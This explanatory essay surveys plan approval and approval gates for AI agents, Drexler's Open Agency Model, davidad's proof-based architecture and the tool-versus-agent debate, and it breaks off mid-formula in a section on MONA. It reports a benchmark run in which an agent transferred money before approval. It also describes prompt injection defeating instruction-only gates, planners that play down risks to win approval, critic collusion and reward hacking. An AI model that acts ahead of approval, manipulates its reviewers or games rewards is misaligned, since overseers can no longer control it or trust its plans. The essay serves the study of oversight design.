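# Plan approval for AI agents: separating planning from human-authorized execution, and what it costs

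## How plan approval works

In plan approval, an AI agent (an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks on someone's behalf) proposes a plan, and a person accepts, revises or rejects the whole plan before any work begins. Any work that follows must stay within stated limits. The most common working examples are the "plan modes" of coding agents such as Google's Gemini CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, which are programs that read, write and run software from a developer's terminal. The best-known general statement of the idea is Eric Drexler's Open Agency Model, which assigns proposing, judging and carrying out plans to separate components.

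### A database migration, from plan to obstacle

Suppose a retailer wants to move its orders from an old MySQL database to PostgreSQL, a different database system. An engineer gives the job to an agent, which starts with read-only access. The agent reads the table definitions, searches the shop's code for every query that uses them, and asks the engineer how long the shop can stay closed. It then writes a plan to back up the database, build the new tables, rehearse the copy on a spare server, close the shop for two hours on Sunday night, copy the live data, point the shop at the new database, and delete the old one.

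The engineer moves the closure from Sunday, a busy night, to Tuesday. She also removes the deletion, because she wants to keep the old database for a month in case it is needed, and then approves the plan. The role that wrote the plan is the planner and the role that carries it out is the executor, though one model may fill both. The system stops between planning and execution at the approval gate and cannot continue without her authorization. The executor then works under limits on tools, permissions, time, budget and scope, which is called bounded execution. Here it might get read-only access to the old database, write access to the new one, and a spending cap for the spare server.

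During the rehearsal, the copy fails because several thousand old orders have all-zero dates, which MySQL could store but PostgreSQL rejects. The planner missed this because it had read the table definitions but not every row. The executor could get the copy running again by leaving these orders out, allowing blank dates, or estimating each date from neighbouring order numbers. The right choice depends on how the accounts department uses the dates, and the database doesn't contain that information.

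Replanning means changing the remaining steps because of something learned during execution. Re-approval means sending the changed plan back to the person before work continues. An executor that replans without re-approval keeps the job moving, but it makes a decision the engineer never saw. Asking first may leave it idle until morning. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a smaller case of the same choice. While an agent is filing expense receipts, the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, and the agent has no record of what the cap is. It might pause and ask whether to fetch the company's expense policy. Anthropic admits that stopping at every such question gives up most of the autonomy that makes an agent useful, but an agent that never stops will sometimes misread what the user wanted.

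Agents sometimes act before their request is approved. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark set in a simulated bank, includes a run in which a manager had approved a transfer of $43,650. The agent, a Gemini model, then found evidence that the right amount was $51,800 and filed a new request. It checked the request, saw that it was still pending, and transferred the larger amount anyway. The manager approved that amount about three minutes later. Although the amount was correct, the run scored zero because the task required approval first. Another Gemini run that transferred the same amount after reading the approval got full marks. Two runs are too few to estimate how often agents act early, but in this case doing so saved only about three minutes.

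### What each kind of review can catch

Many agents instead use per-action approval, in which a person allows or refuses each step, such as a shell command, just before it runs. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 production agent systems and found approval during execution in 15, mostly for single commands or calls. One request to restructure a login module can set off dozens of approval prompts. This leads to approval fatigue, which *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from Anthropic, describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues had already worried that approval would become a rubber stamp in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper from the GPT-4 period. The remaining option is to let the agent finish and review its work afterwards.

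These arrangements let different mistakes through, and any of them could happen in the migration. If the planner proposes sending the order tables to an outside conversion service, that step is one line in the plan, and an engineer who knows the company's privacy rules will probably strike it out. If the engineer approves each command separately, the upload may be the fortieth prompt of the afternoon and look much like the others. If the engineer reviews only the finished work, the customers' data has already left the company, and withdrawing the agent's access will not bring it back.

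Reading a plan, however carefully, cannot reveal a mistake made in carrying it out. Suppose the approved plan puts the rehearsal on the spare server, but the executor connects to the live one. Someone who approves each command can catch this if she reads the server's name. Other faults appear only in the result. If the conversion rounds every price to a whole number, the plan was sensible and each command may have looked ordinary, but comparing last month's sales in the two databases exposes the fault in a minute. Review afterwards is good at catching such faults, but it doesn't help when the harm can't be undone. Shavit and colleagues therefore proposed that actions a person can review only after the fact should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval.

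Plan approval, then, works best as a check on the agent's overall approach. Anthropic reports that this is where its users most want to exercise judgment, though this is the company's impression of its own product and it gives no figures. Reviewing the approach also matters for security, because the permissions a task needs depend on the plan, as Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*. They propose that, among plans of adequate quality, the planner should first look for one that needs no permissions beyond those the agent already holds. In their example, an agent can prepare a report from approved records on the local machine, or retrieve a broader dataset and send it to a hosted analysis service. Every permission the hosted plan requires may be essential to that plan but unnecessary for producing the report.

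A person can see this only if the planner presents the alternative. Gemini CLI may present different implementation options to the user before it drafts anything. But in *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, the software developer Armin Ronacher (2025) found that Claude Code's planning prompt told the model to include only its recommended approach in the final plan.

### How software holds the gate shut

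The harness usually stops an agent at an approval gate. It is the software around the model that supplies its tools, manages its context and checks its permissions. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, treat approval gates as part of the harness and distinguish them from the model's competence. Gemini CLI is a good example because Google documents its mechanism in detail. Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin announced plan mode in March 2026 in *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*, and one of their sample requests was to research how to migrate a database.

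Google's *Plan Mode* lists the few tools an agent can use while plan mode is on. The agent can read files, list directories, search the code and the web, and call helper agents that investigate the codebase. It can also use read-only connections to outside systems, so the retailer's agent could inspect a PostgreSQL schema, though by default the user confirms such calls. It can write only Markdown files in a folder reserved for plans. The list leaves out the general shell, which can run almost any command, but users can add particular commands, such as the one that displays a repository's status.

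The agent can pause its research and use the `ask_user` tool to offer the user a set of options or request a missing fact. It is supposed to reach an informal agreement with the user on strategy before it drafts the formal plan. To finish, it calls the `exit_plan_mode` tool. Google's *Gemini CLI planning tools* describes what happens next. The harness checks that the plan file exists and has content, shows it to the user, who can also edit the file directly, and requests formal approval. If the user rejects the plan, the agent stays in plan mode and receives the user's comments. If the user approves, the session moves to one of two modes, depending on whether the user wants to confirm each edit or have edits accepted automatically. With automatic model selection on, a Pro model with stronger reasoning does the planning and a faster Flash model does the implementation. If the Pro model is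 unavailable, the program silently falls back to a faster one.

Each time the model tries to use a tool, a policy engine finds the matching rule with the highest priority and, depending on that rule, allows the call, denies it or asks the user. According to Google's *Policy engine*, a tool that a rule denies outright is hidden from the model. Permissions that the user granted in a looser mode do not carry over into plan mode.

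This is an enforced gate: it holds whether or not the model cooperates. It does need a person on the other side. When Gemini CLI runs without one, as in an automated script, the policy engine approves the exit from plan mode by itself and the session switches to a mode that approves all tool calls. A plan still gets written, but nobody has to agree to it. xAI's *Plan Mode* describes a stricter choice for interactive sessions, where the plan review stays in place even if the user has set the agent to approve everything else automatically. (Google replaced Gemini CLI with Antigravity CLI for unpaid and Google One users on 18 June 2026.)

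A gate can also be just an instruction to the model. When Ronacher examined Claude Code's plan mode in December 2025, he found that the file-editing tools were still available, not read-only as he had expected. The model instead received recurring reminders that it was in read-only mode and must not change anything. Wang and colleagues sharply criticize this type of safeguard because a model compromised by a malicious instruction hidden in a document is also the one interpreting the rule that should restrain it.

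Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, describes a stricter rule: Claude Code blocks edits until the user approves the plan, except in sessions where the user has enabled the option to bypass all permissions. Ronacher usually runs Claude Code with all permissions granted, so part of what he saw may be due to this exception rather than an older design.

Some gates combine software restrictions with prompt instructions. In one configuration of AgentScope, a framework for building agents, the software blocks the editing tools but leaves the shell available for investigation, with only a prompt instruction to keep it read-only. AgentScope's *Plan Mode* acknowledges that this guarantee is weaker, since the model could still change things through the shell, and recommends adding a sandboxed file system.

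### What an approval binds

Even an enforced gate controls only the move from planning to execution. When a Gemini CLI user approves a plan, the session changes mode and makes the same file-writing tools available whatever the plan contains. The executor receives the steps as text to follow. Claude Code works similarly, but the person approving the plan also chooses how later actions are checked. The software can ask about each edit or use "auto mode", in which a second model screens actions and blocks production migrations by default. In auto mode, the retailer's engineer could approve a plan and still find the live copy blocked the next night.

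Zhou and Zhang distinguish between a grant, which delegates part of the user's authority to the agent under stated conditions, and an approval, which explicitly confirms a sensitive operation or enlarges the grant. Either one binds the agent only as far as software turns it into checks, and restrictions can be lost in that translation. In their example, a user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the system issues a general credential for sending mail. The mail service validates the credential correctly, and nothing prevents the agent from sending a copy to Bob. The equivalent in the migration would be giving the agent an administrator's password for both databases when the engineer had agreed only to reading one and writing to the other.

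Two executors can also overspend a shared budget if each receives the full spending cap, because each can stay within its limit while together they spend double the cap. A job that times out may have finished, so retrying it can repeat its effect. Zhou and Zhang propose that the system reserve part of the shared limit before each operation and give repeated attempts the same identifier, so that a service can recognize the duplicate.

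*Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) treats a partial approval as creating two obligations, to finish what the person approved and to leave alone what she refused. On that reading, if the agent deleted the old database, the step the engineer struck out, it would still be a violation even if the agent then restored the database from the backup. A newly disclosed price or a changed condition may call for a new decision.

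Approvals can also become outdated. Shavit and colleagues suggested that agents periodically "time out" until a human reviews and reauthorizes them. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) goes much further with EffectMatch, a system that ties each approval to a particular target, task state, plan revision, policy and expiry time, and allows it to be used only once. A change in the target, the value, the revision or the state cancels the approval. A crash partway through still uses it up, so a restart cannot repeat the effect. For a shop whose orders change every minute, how well this works depends heavily on what counts as the state. If every new order counts, the approval lapses almost at once, but if only the table definitions count, the check misses the zero dates.

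### Delay, quality and open-ended work

Plan approval can delay the work and change its quality. The delay is the time the planner takes to write the plan and the time the person takes to notice and read it, repeated for every re-approval. Quality can improve or suffer. The engineer's edits kept the retailer from closing on its busiest night, but a person can also make a good plan worse by editing it, and an executor can keep following an approved plan after the facts have changed.

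Both are hardest to judge on open-ended work, where nobody can fully state the steps, and sometimes the success criteria, at the start. Wang and colleagues argue that no scheme fixed in advance can completely authorize such work, because new sub-goals emerge and the outside world changes while the agent is working. Zhou and Zhang propose authorizing it in stages. The user first permits limited exploration. The agent then looks for an adequate plan within its permissions and asks the user separately for any expansion. An approval covers further calls within its scope, which reduces interruptions. Without a separate check, however, the executor decides whether a surprise falls within that scope, and it could reasonably class the zero dates as a technical detail.

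xAI recommends its plan mode for ambiguous architecture, unclear requirements and high-impact restructuring, and advises users to skip it for obvious fixes and changes with only one sensible path. This is reasonable advice, and it puts the gate where the first plan is least likely to survive. On a small, well-understood change the delay is roughly the time it takes to read a page. On an open-ended job nobody knows beforehand how many re-approvals will follow, and the false starts that a good review prevented never appear in any log.

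Judging quality requires a standard. The migration mostly has one, since the engineer can compare row counts and sales totals. A request to find out why customers abandon their baskets and fix the problem has no standard that everyone would accept in advance, and reading the plan may change what the person wants. An agent could follow the approved plan for that request exactly and still leave the shop no better off.

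## The Open Agency Model and the argument for separating roles

Eric Drexler, now a senior research fellow at RAND Europe, posted the essay *The Open Agency Model* on the forum LessWrong in early 2023. He argues that very capable AI could do most of the planning and work on large projects, such as building a factory, deploying a communication system or developing a drug, and people could still direct it, provided that no single opaque system holds the goal, makes the plan and carries it out.

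### Two pictures of advanced AI

In most discussions of how to control advanced AI, people have imagined one powerful agent that both plans and acts. Drexler calls this the unitary-agent frame and contrasts it with his open-agency frame on four points.

| | Unitary agent | Open agency |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Sit inside the agent and by default include gaining power | Reach several planning models as prompts |
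| Plans | Sit inside the agent, perhaps unreadable and in effect secret | Compete with one another, and independent evaluators help with the choice |
| Actions | Come from the same agent, possibly against opposition | Come in small steps from different task-specific agents |
| Control | People face a powerful and possibly deceptive agent | Independent monitors and evaluators guide changes to the plan |

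If the retailer's migration were run this way, the engineer's request would first go to several models. One might propose the two-hour closure, another a continuous copy that keeps the shop open, and a third moving only new orders. Other models would criticize these plans, one looking for ways they could lose data and another checking their cost. Once a plan was chosen, one agent would make the backup and another would build the new tables, each with its own schedule and budget. When the copy failed on the all-zero dates, a monitor would report it and the planning models would revise their plans.

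The argument depends heavily on what it means to reject a plan. Rejecting a unitary agent's plan means opposing the agent, because the plan is what the agent intends to do, whereas a generative model's plan is one of many outputs, most of which people ordinarily discard. Drexler could say this with some confidence in early 2023, when he described large language models as systems that do not seek goals. Even then, he conceded in a footnote that such models can simulate characters who do, and that some had threatened perceived enemies. He called agents built from language models opaque and unitary, and "perhaps not the best point of departure" for safe AI. Many of today's coding agents are close to that description, but they also have a plan mode.

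### Four safety claims and what they assume

An AI system is corrigible if it lets people correct it or change its goals. An agent pursuing a goal has a reason to resist such changes, because it is less likely to achieve that goal if someone gives it a different one. In Drexler's account, a planning model's goal is part of its prompt, so people can change the goal by writing a different prompt. This assumes that training has given the model no lasting goals of its own and that the system's components don't acquire one together.

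Plans should also be easier to read in an open agency, because the planner has to pass them to another component in a form that component can interpret. Drexler adds that people may be able to interpret them too, "with caveats", and that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. But a clear plan can still leave out why the planner preferred it. A critic in the comments on *The Open Agency Model* argued that developers would have to inspect the model's internal activity for signs of deception whichever architecture they chose.

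The worry about power-seeking is that more money and computing power help with almost any open-ended goal. Drexler's answer is to assign bounded tasks with deadlines and budgets. The same critic saw no reason a developer couldn't put those limits on a unitary agent, and Gemini CLI's policy engine restricts the tools of a single model. Another commenter observed that some ordinary tasks, such as marketing or dividing a company's budget, are about gaining or allocating resources. A deadline on a marketing task doesn't limit what the system may promise customers.

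The argument about alignment, meaning whether a system's goals match what people want, is that people may have only one chance to set the goals of a dominant agent but can keep developing and redirecting the parts of an agency. This holds if early mistakes are visible and small enough to recover from. The critic replied that people might also have only one chance to deploy an open agency if it really had general intelligence.

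Drexler claims that separate roles, small steps and visible plans would make imperfect alignment methods more effective and failures less catastrophic, without claiming that every component would be safe. How much they help depends on whether the components make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three critics misses a dangerous step one time in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or once in 125 cases. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all three miss it one time in five, so the two extra critics add expense without reducing the risk.

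Critics might also collude with the planner. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, one of Drexler's later essays, argues that collusion becomes harder as the number of actors grows and their knowledge and abilities become more varied, especially if some have adversarial roles such as auditor or competitor. This is plausible, but it gives developers a reason to pay for different models.

### Who fills the roles, and where the person stands

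The Open Agency Model specifies roles and the relationships between them, but not which systems fill them. Drexler warns against reading it as a proposal to keep AI systems weak or narrow, since models of any capability could fill every role. Some of his critics object that one role would then contain all the dangerous intelligence. A developer could even have one model write the plan in one session, criticize it in a second and carry it out in a third. This is easy to set up, but it gives up much of the independence that the critic role was supposed to provide.

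Drexler defines the human role less clearly. People supply the goals and direct the systems' development. Critics, which may be software, "help select" the plan, but Drexler doesn't specify who makes the final choice or whether work must wait for that choice. He also doesn't require a person to accept revisions that result from monitoring.

Commenters on *The Open Agency Model* disagreed about whether human involvement would slow the system down. One expected delays at the human components in Drexler's diagram. Another pointed out that some arrows reached evaluation and implementation without passing through the humans, so an AI model could judge whether a plan met people's preferences. The first commenter had assumed that the system would consult people on each decision, and withdrew the objection. Using a model to evaluate plans removes most of the delay, but it also removes most of the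 human approval.

Drexler later gave a clearer answer in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an essay from around the start of 2026 that summarizes two years of his essays. In it, people choose among plans with help from AI advisers that identify problems and clarify trade-offs. Specialized systems then carry out bounded tasks, and assessment of the results can change both the means and the ends. Drexler produced the essay in a similar way, with Claude summarizing the core of the series while he steered the revisions and edited the result. His model is close to plan approval, but when a plan changes, he still doesn't require execution to stop until a person has approved the new one.

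Choosing among finished plans also gives the system very little information about what the person wants. A commenter on *The Open Agency Model* showed this with deliberately extreme numbers. Picking one proposal out of four billion conveys log₂(4,000,000,000), or about 32 bits (four bytes), while a proposal for an advanced task contains at least kilobytes. If the person compared proposals in pairs, and the planner used each answer to write the next pair, the same four billion proposals would yield two billion bits. The commenter concluded that the model should rely less on selection and more on feedback.

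Choosing one of four migration plans, a realistic number, conveys at most two bits of information, and a yes or no conveys at most one. The engineer conveyed more when she moved the closure to Tuesday and struck out the deletion. By this measure, much of the value of plan approval comes from being able to revise the plan.

### The argument about cost

Drexler discusses cost in one short paragraph. He accepts that unitary agents may be efficient and unproblematic for narrow tasks that one person does in fast decision cycles, such as playing board games or driving cars. Large projects require several skills and technologies, coordinated over time. He argues that the structure of this work and its lines of accountability are reasons not to merge planning, strategic decisions, management, the work itself, reporting and auditing into one opaque process. If they were merged, he writes, "the costs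 would be high, and any gains in simplicity would be illusory."

Drexler gives no figures, but his earlier *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) explains why he thinks the simplicity is illusory. In engineering design, someone or something has to discuss what the client wants, translate it into technical specifications, generate and test candidate designs, and store the useful ones for later. A black-box agent that designs things must also do all this, but the steps are hidden.

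Drexler's argument about the steps is convincing, but it leaves out the handovers between them. Writing and reading a plan takes time, and the executor has to work from the plan without everything the planner saw. A single system working straight through would avoid much of this. Drexler offers no measurements to show whether the handovers do more harm than the mistakes they expose would have done.

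He relies on an analogy with human organizations. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes planning teams that generate alternatives, decision-makers who choose among them, and operational units that work within set scopes and budgets. People build spacecraft that reach the Moon even though no single person understands everything involved. One commenter on *The Open Agency Model* took the argument to be that large projects already carry heavy coordination overhead, so such overhead can't be prohibitive. That follows, but a workable arrangement can still be slower or require more resources than the alternatives.

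Organizations divide work partly because nobody has the time or knowledge to do all of it. A sufficiently capable model might not have that limit, and Drexler's own point that it could fill any role weakens this part of the analogy with organizations. Organizations also divide work because people shouldn't audit their own accounts, which applies to AI however capable it becomes. The analogy therefore supports separating the critic from the planner more strongly than it supports separating the planner from the executor.

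The one estimate in the comments comes from a defender of the Open Agency Model, who guessed that it would need 10 to 20 times as much hardware to run because many models would answer each question. The defender thought the extra hardware was justified wherever the user is accountable for harm. The estimate leaves out the time of the people involved.

### What the 2019 report says about oversight and speed

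*Reframing Superintelligence*, which Drexler wrote at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contains most of the ideas behind the Open Agency Model. He called this earlier version Comprehensive AI Services. In it, general intelligence consists of a growing range of services, such as translation or engineering design, including one that develops new services. This process produces agents, among other things, but doesn't need an agent to drive it.

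One section of the report has the title "Human oversight need not impede fast, recursive AI technology improvement". That sounds like an answer to worries about the delay from plan approval, but it concerns something else. Drexler distinguishes three kinds of human involvement in research and development:

- participation, in which people act inside the process and may delay it;
- guidance, in which they set objectives and assess results;
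- monitoring, in which they watch for problems and can intervene.

He argues that guidance and monitoring can happen outside the main loop of research and so needn't slow it. An approval gate stops work inside the loop, so it counts as human participation in the research. He also limits the argument to basic AI research, such as algorithms and training methods. He leaves out applications with direct effects on the world, which he writes often need extensive human involvement. Migrating a shop's orders is such an application.

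For applications, Drexler instead treats oversight of design as a source of value, because finding out what people want is part of designing something for them. Laws and institutional rules often require such oversight in biomedical research anyway. He also warns that oversight isn't sufficient, because systems that give people what they think they want can still do great harm.

Drexler thinks speed matters most for tactical decisions, such as guiding missiles or trading shares, and he expects AI to take control of these. Strategic decisions leave time to deliberate, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also offer people excellent options. If time is short, he suggests, a decision-maker could scan the options and make a quick gut choice. That would keep the delay small but give up most of the review, and the outcome would then depend on whatever produced the options.

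His other suggestion is more useful for work that changes along the way. A person can approve a strategy that already includes fast responses to later events. Drexler's example is United States nuclear strategy, which planners have revised over decades and which provides for an immediate counterstrike. The retailer's engineer could likewise approve a rule that the executor sets aside any rejected order and lists it for the accounts department. The job would then continue past the zero dates without re-approval. Such a rule works only for kinds of surprises that someone foresaw. Drexler expected that surprises requiring people to rethink the whole strategy very quickly would be rare. Smaller surprises are common in open-ended work, though few need a response within seconds.

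For cases that no rule covers, Drexler proposes that a system learn to predict what people care about and what they would approve, and that it ask when it expects a person to be concerned and is unsure whether they would approve. An executor that worked this way would stop at the zero dates if it could tell that accountants care about dates. But it would have to recognize such concerns in the cases it knows least about.

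The report also explains how a planner might come to manipulate the person who approves its plans. Let V be the value of a plan if it is carried out and A the probability that the person accepts it, and count a rejected plan as zero. A planner optimized for results maximizes A × V, so it gains by raising A, for instance by playing down a risk. A planner optimized for results conditional on acceptance maximizes V alone. Suppose a candid plan is worth 10 and has a 50 per cent chance of acceptance, while a more appealing plan is worth 8 and has a 90 per cent chance. The first planner scores them at 5 and 7.2 and offers the appealing plan, while the second scores them at 10 and 8 and offers the candid one.

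Drexler concludes that advisers needn't have any reason to manipulate, but that competition may still favour manipulative ones because customers choose products whose advice they like. A company that trained its planner on how often users press "approve" would be training it to raise A.

### Proofs in place of approval

David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, took the name and many of the high-level ideas for his Open Agency Architecture from Drexler. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation by Kolly and Segerie that Dalrymple proofread, describes a system for ending the period of acute danger from advanced AI. In this system, people mainly approve a description of the world and a list of outcomes that must not happen. Software then searches for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and tries to prove that it avoids the listed outcomes.

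Language models close to human ability would draft the description as a formal model covering everything from chemistry upwards, and people would check it line by line. Other language models would help people state their requirements in the same formal language and look for situations that meet every requirement but still leave people unhappy. Most requirements would be prohibitions, since these are easier to state than a full account of what is good. Kolly and Segerie give Dalrymple's example that someone who knows nothing about music can still protect people's hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels.

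Because any one model of the world may be wrong, the proof has to hold across a set of them. In simplified form, the condition on a policy π is

min over m in M of E_m[s(π)] ≥ b

where M is the set of world models, s(π) is how well the policy meets a requirement, E_m is the expected value if model m is correct, and b is the guaranteed minimum. Several policies may pass. A bargaining program then compares what each would be worth to each group with a stake in the outcome, and picks one. The winning policy is a neural network, so nobody can read it as the engineer read her migration plan, although people can still test it and examine its workings before use.

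For the retailer, this would mean approving a formal description of both databases and a rule that no order may be lost or altered. A proof could then show that the migration obeys the rule. If every version of the description assumed valid dates, the proof would be correct but the copy would still fail. A person reading a plan can also overlook a false assumption, but the formal method depends entirely on finding it beforehand.

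Dalrymple limits the damage by limiting how long the AI runs. In Kolly and Segerie's example, the main policy runs for about a week and the narrow agents under it for about a minute. Their rewards turn negative if they run past the limit, so training should teach them to stop. Dalrymple compares this to a shutdown timer rather than a shutdown button. If the results are poor, people can delete the policy and repeat the modelling, planning and checking. Review therefore happens on a schedule, whereas a coding agent needs re-approval when its plan changes.

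Kolly and Segerie expected the preparation to require major laboratories to stop building larger models for at least a year, although Dalrymple thought the world model would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. Researchers could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022, but they could check trained agents only in simple environments. The mathematics would also be hard for humans to review. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on it, estimated that three people in the world fully understood it.

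Turan, Collins and colleagues, including Dalrymple, planned to begin with a small version of the architecture that helps institutions divide a budget among proposals without exceeding the total. Experts predict the effects of each division, and the people affected say what matters to them. The program looks for the division that maximizes the product of everyone's gains over a fallback. For recurring decisions such as quarterly funding, they suggest planning for the whole period while expecting to plan again at every decision point. This accommodates replanning better than a single approval at the start, but it works because funding rounds come at known times. They also admit that formalization and verification in the full architecture might slow AI development.

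Dalrymple stopped using the name in 2024, when he set out a successor called Safeguarded AI for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

### Organizations that resist changes of goal

The comparison with human organizations can also be used against Drexler. The critic in the comments on *The Open Agency Model* pointed out that corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies all have many parts, yet their goals can be notoriously hard to change. Even if every component were well aligned, the whole could end up doing something nobody wanted, as happens in harmful corporations full of decent people. On this view, we can infer little about the whole system from the fact that each planning model takes its goal from a prompt.

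Another commenter said that pressure on every component to obtain a larger budget could cause this. A defender replied that components are also under pressure not to deceive, because deception leaves a record in the logs, 10 or 20 other models are answering the same question, and people will stop using a model they catch deceiving them. This is a reasonable answer to the risk of a component lying, but it does less to address gradual drift, in which each component reports honestly on its own task and nobody is assigned to ask whether the project should continue.

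Drexler comes closest to an answer in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, where he writes that the problem of corrigibility doesn't arise "when plans include plans for revising plans". But companies with boards and states with procedures for amending their constitutions can still be hard to redirect. His remark that AI components needn't have the personal agendas and ambitions of human staff is a better reply. If organizations resist change mainly because their members have jobs and status to lose, an AI agency might change course easily. But if the resistance comes from budgets, targets and procedures, an agency built on the same pattern would probably resist change too.

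Drexler doesn't analyze a specific system to show which is more likely. In the discussion of *How and Why to Read Drexler on AI*, a reader complained that his recent writing offers big metaphors without explaining any mechanism. That complaint is too harsh on the 2019 report, but fair on this point. The critic of the 2023 essay asked for an analysis of concrete architectures. The same critic asked whether easily changed goals are even desirable, since whoever controls the prompt can change them. A developer could begin by changing the goal halfway through a long project and measuring how much of the later work still served the old one.

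## Objections in theory: dangerous plans, replanning and competitive pressure

### A system that only shows its plans

The idea of letting AI plan while people decide is older than the Open Agency Model. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that worked on the safety of very advanced AI. One of his objections, which a forum user reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute assumed such an AI would be an agent, when he thought it could be a tool.

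An agent and a tool both start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, using a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool displays it, along with its likely results and other high-scoring options, and leaves the decision to the user. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which ranks routes and shows the best one but has no goal that would be served by tricking the driver into taking it. He observed that programmers can separate calculating from executing in most existing software, and he suspected, without much confidence, that the same is true of intelligence in general.

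*Tools versus agents*, a forum post about his proposal, describes a hypothetical AI that has to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans, one to kill everyone and one to cure all diseases. If the AI is a tool, a person sees both plans before either is carried out and can reject the first.

Few dangerous plans would be so easy to spot. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied to Karnofsky that a system able to solve problems people can't solve would also give answers they couldn't check. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full explanation is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planning system recommends a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer, nobody can tell by reading the sequence whether the protein will fold as predicted. A commenter on Karnofsky's original post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, expected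 most of the benefit of very capable AI to come from plans like these, which people would follow without really understanding why.

Karnofsky could ask for plans that people understand, but the planner would then need a measure of understanding, and Yudkowsky thought each obvious measure would go wrong. If the planner scores plans by how accurately the user predicts their results, a harmful plan can score well as long as the user foresees the harm. If it scores them by how good the results are, as the system defines good, a false explanation can score well because it leads the user to act as the plan requires.

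Karnofsky answered that developers already cope with software that doesn't think as people do, such as Google Maps. Yudkowsky pointed to the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. That entry blended 107 algorithms and would be much harder to explain. Karnofsky suspected that the winning team had good interfaces for seeing why their system recommended what it did. Neither had evidence about far more capable systems. One commenter on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* granted that a tool might be somewhat safer than an agent, but thought the mathematics would be hardly any easier to get right.

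The objection is most convincing when a plan is hard to check as well as to find. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, researchers took about 30 years to develop a program that can solve any position of a Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves, but anyone can check one of its solutions by making the moves. The DNA sequence is harder to check, though a laboratory could make the protein and test it before a patient takes it. The worst effects of a plan to reform a country's economy may appear only after the whole country has adopted it.

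Yudkowsky's later list of difficulties, *AGI Ruin*, makes a similar distinction about time. He is worried about problems that people have to solve on the first critical try, and he doesn't claim that anything on the list would be impossible to solve with a hundred years and unlimited retries. The objection hardly applies to the retailer's engineer, who can rehearse her migration on a spare server and restore a backup, but it applies much more to plans that nobody can test on a small scale or undo.

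### When showing a plan is itself an action

In a later forum exchange, two commenters disagreed about whether making a plan is separable from carrying it out. One argued that displaying a plan already affects the world, because the people who read it are the first part of the system that carries it out. On this view, a hostile superintelligence that could only produce plans would still win.

The second commenter replied that this depends on whether the planner's search scores each plan by what would happen if someone carried it out or by what would happen if someone saw it. The example was a newly built planner asked for a plan to make as many paperclips as possible. Nothing in its search would favor a plan for its effect on the person reading it. The first commenter agreed about a new planner but expected this to change, because people would penalize manipulative plans and their reactions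 would then become part of the score. The second thought this would happen only if the system had an extra layer that collected data on people's preferences and modelled them.

This is the difference between Drexler's two planners, one of which gains by making its plans more likely to be accepted. According to the exchange, a planner can also change from one kind to the other after release. Correcting bad plans is sensible, but if the corrections are used in training, the planner may learn which faults reviewers notice.

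Nate Soares, who led the Singularity Institute's successor, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought that separating the parts wouldn't help at all. He expected dividing a system into services to either leave out what makes intelligence powerful or put so much of it into one service that that service contained the whole alignment problem. He had also described a "sharp left turn", when a system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its alignment doesn't. If this happened inside the planner, the rest of the agency would be relying on a component whose alignment no longer held.

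When a commenter put this remark to David Dalrymple, he agreed that the policy search in his architecture would contain most of the dangerous ability, and he relied on the formal checks to direct it to the right objective. He also accepted that his design avoided the central problem, if that problem is building a system that humanity could safely defer to forever. Another participant thought the central problem was the more modest one of building a system that gains understanding people lack and uses it for something impressive without killing them. Dalrymple replied that his system would mostly consolidate known science before the search began, and that the new ideas would be engineering ideas.

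Dalrymple's answer locates the danger but doesn't remove it, because his checks still pass any effect that nobody thought to forbid.

A predictor might catch some of those effects. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" trained to explain data and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. Used as a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes various harms and block the action if the risk exceeded a limit people had chosen. Its training objective wouldn't depend on interaction with the real world, so that the predictor wouldn't gain by influencing events. A reviewer could then judge a plan without tracing every effect, but would have to trust the predictor on plans that have no precedent. The proposal is a research plan, so nobody yet knows how well such a predictor would work.

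### Training on what an overseer can foresee

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tried to keep a system from learning incomprehensible plans in the first place. They work with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens those that earn reward. They address reward hacking, where a system earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want, and focus on hacks that take several steps, none of which would be enough alone.

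Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action a in state s that maximizes

r(s, a) + expected future rewards.

A system can therefore learn a step that pays off much later for reasons no person understands. MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", maximizes only

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

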